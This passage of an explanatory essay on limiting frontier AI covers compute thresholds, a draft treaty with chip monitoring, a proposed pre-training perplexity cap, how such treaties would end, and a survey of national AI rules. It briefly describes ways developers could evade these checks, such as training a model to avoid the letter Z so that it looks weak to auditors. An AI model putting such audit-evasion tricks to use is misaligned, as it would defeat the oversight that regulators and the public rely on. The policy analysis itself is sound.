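Computation is easier to police than intelligence because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and let inspectors into data centres. Anyone could keep a cluster of up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

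Under this exemption, a small laboratory could cheat on the monitoring rule fairly easily, but it would struggle to reach the banned range without more chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them running at half their top speed would perform about 8 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, they would pass 10²² operations in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴.

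Under the draft, states would give up a great deal. Companies could no longer train models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations respectively, though people could keep using existing models. The draft would also restrict some research and use interviews and whistleblowers to help detect violations. Its drafters accept that the United States would lose its lead and that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

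In December 2026, Anthropic gave critics of computation limits a new argument. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, stated in a post that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Many had used far fewer. Kaplan's essay, published at almost the same time, makes the same disclosure. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computation.

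The disclosure is a more immediate problem for California's threshold than for the draft treaty. California's law starts at 10²⁶ operations, so it may miss most of a leading company's models. The draft treaty bans training at a hundredth of that amount, so it would probably still have stopped most of them. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov argued that the effect on a treaty depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities require, and noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

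The longer-term objection is stronger. As methods improve, developers need less computation for the same result. If the amount fell by two-thirds every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years. With a sixfold improvement each year, that would take about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues anticipated this, so their draft also restricts research into better methods. But research is harder to police than chips, which inspectors can count, because an idea for a better training method may fit in an email.

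### A limit on a model's measured ability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies limit a different quantity, called loss or perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model gave the correct next words in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

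A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models better. Unlike a limit on computation, a perplexity limit would automatically account for better methods.

Kaplan points out that a limit on pre-training loss also ignores the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that this second stage alone might produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also show that a developer could cheat by training a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and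 it would appear to be extremely weak. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as part of a wider slowdown. They worry that researchers would keep discovering better methods while it was in force, and that a company could use them all at once when the limit ended or the company broke its promise.

### When the limits would end

Most supporters of these limits want them to last only until AI is safe enough, so a treaty would need a way to decide when it is. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied state can leave.

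A fixed end date would be clear, but companies expecting the limit to lapse could spend that time preparing to race. A council of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments could disagree with its verdict and resent being bound by it. Finke recommends combining the two. The limit would hold for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier by giving four months' notice.

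The notice period is four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If a country outside the treaty began building one, members would have time to respond. The period will need revising if construction gets faster. Under Finke's plan, governments would still be tempted to reconsider just as the technology became more useful to them, which is how the balloon ban of 1899 ended.

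### What national laws already prohibit

National rules match the proposed red lines poorly. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three areas, eleven had provisions in all four, and just five had more than one provision in each. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law.

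The survey covers some of the four proposed bans better than others. It excludes defence and national security, where many rules are secret, so it cannot show whether any country has a law on AI and nuclear launches. It does count rules on AI that helps people acquire biological weapons, and on loss of control, which it defines to include systems that recursively improve themselves. The prohibitions it found mostly target conduct, but a ban on superintelligence or on models that can design pathogens would target an ability and would require someone to test the model before release.

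Few countries are ready for that. Almost every body in the sample that evaluates AI lacks the power to act on its findings, and four in five of the institutions responsible for the rules had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can correct such weaknesses at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. A regulator with the power to block a model's release would be useful under a rule on biological weapons or on self-improvement, and a government could create one without waiting for Washington and Beijing.
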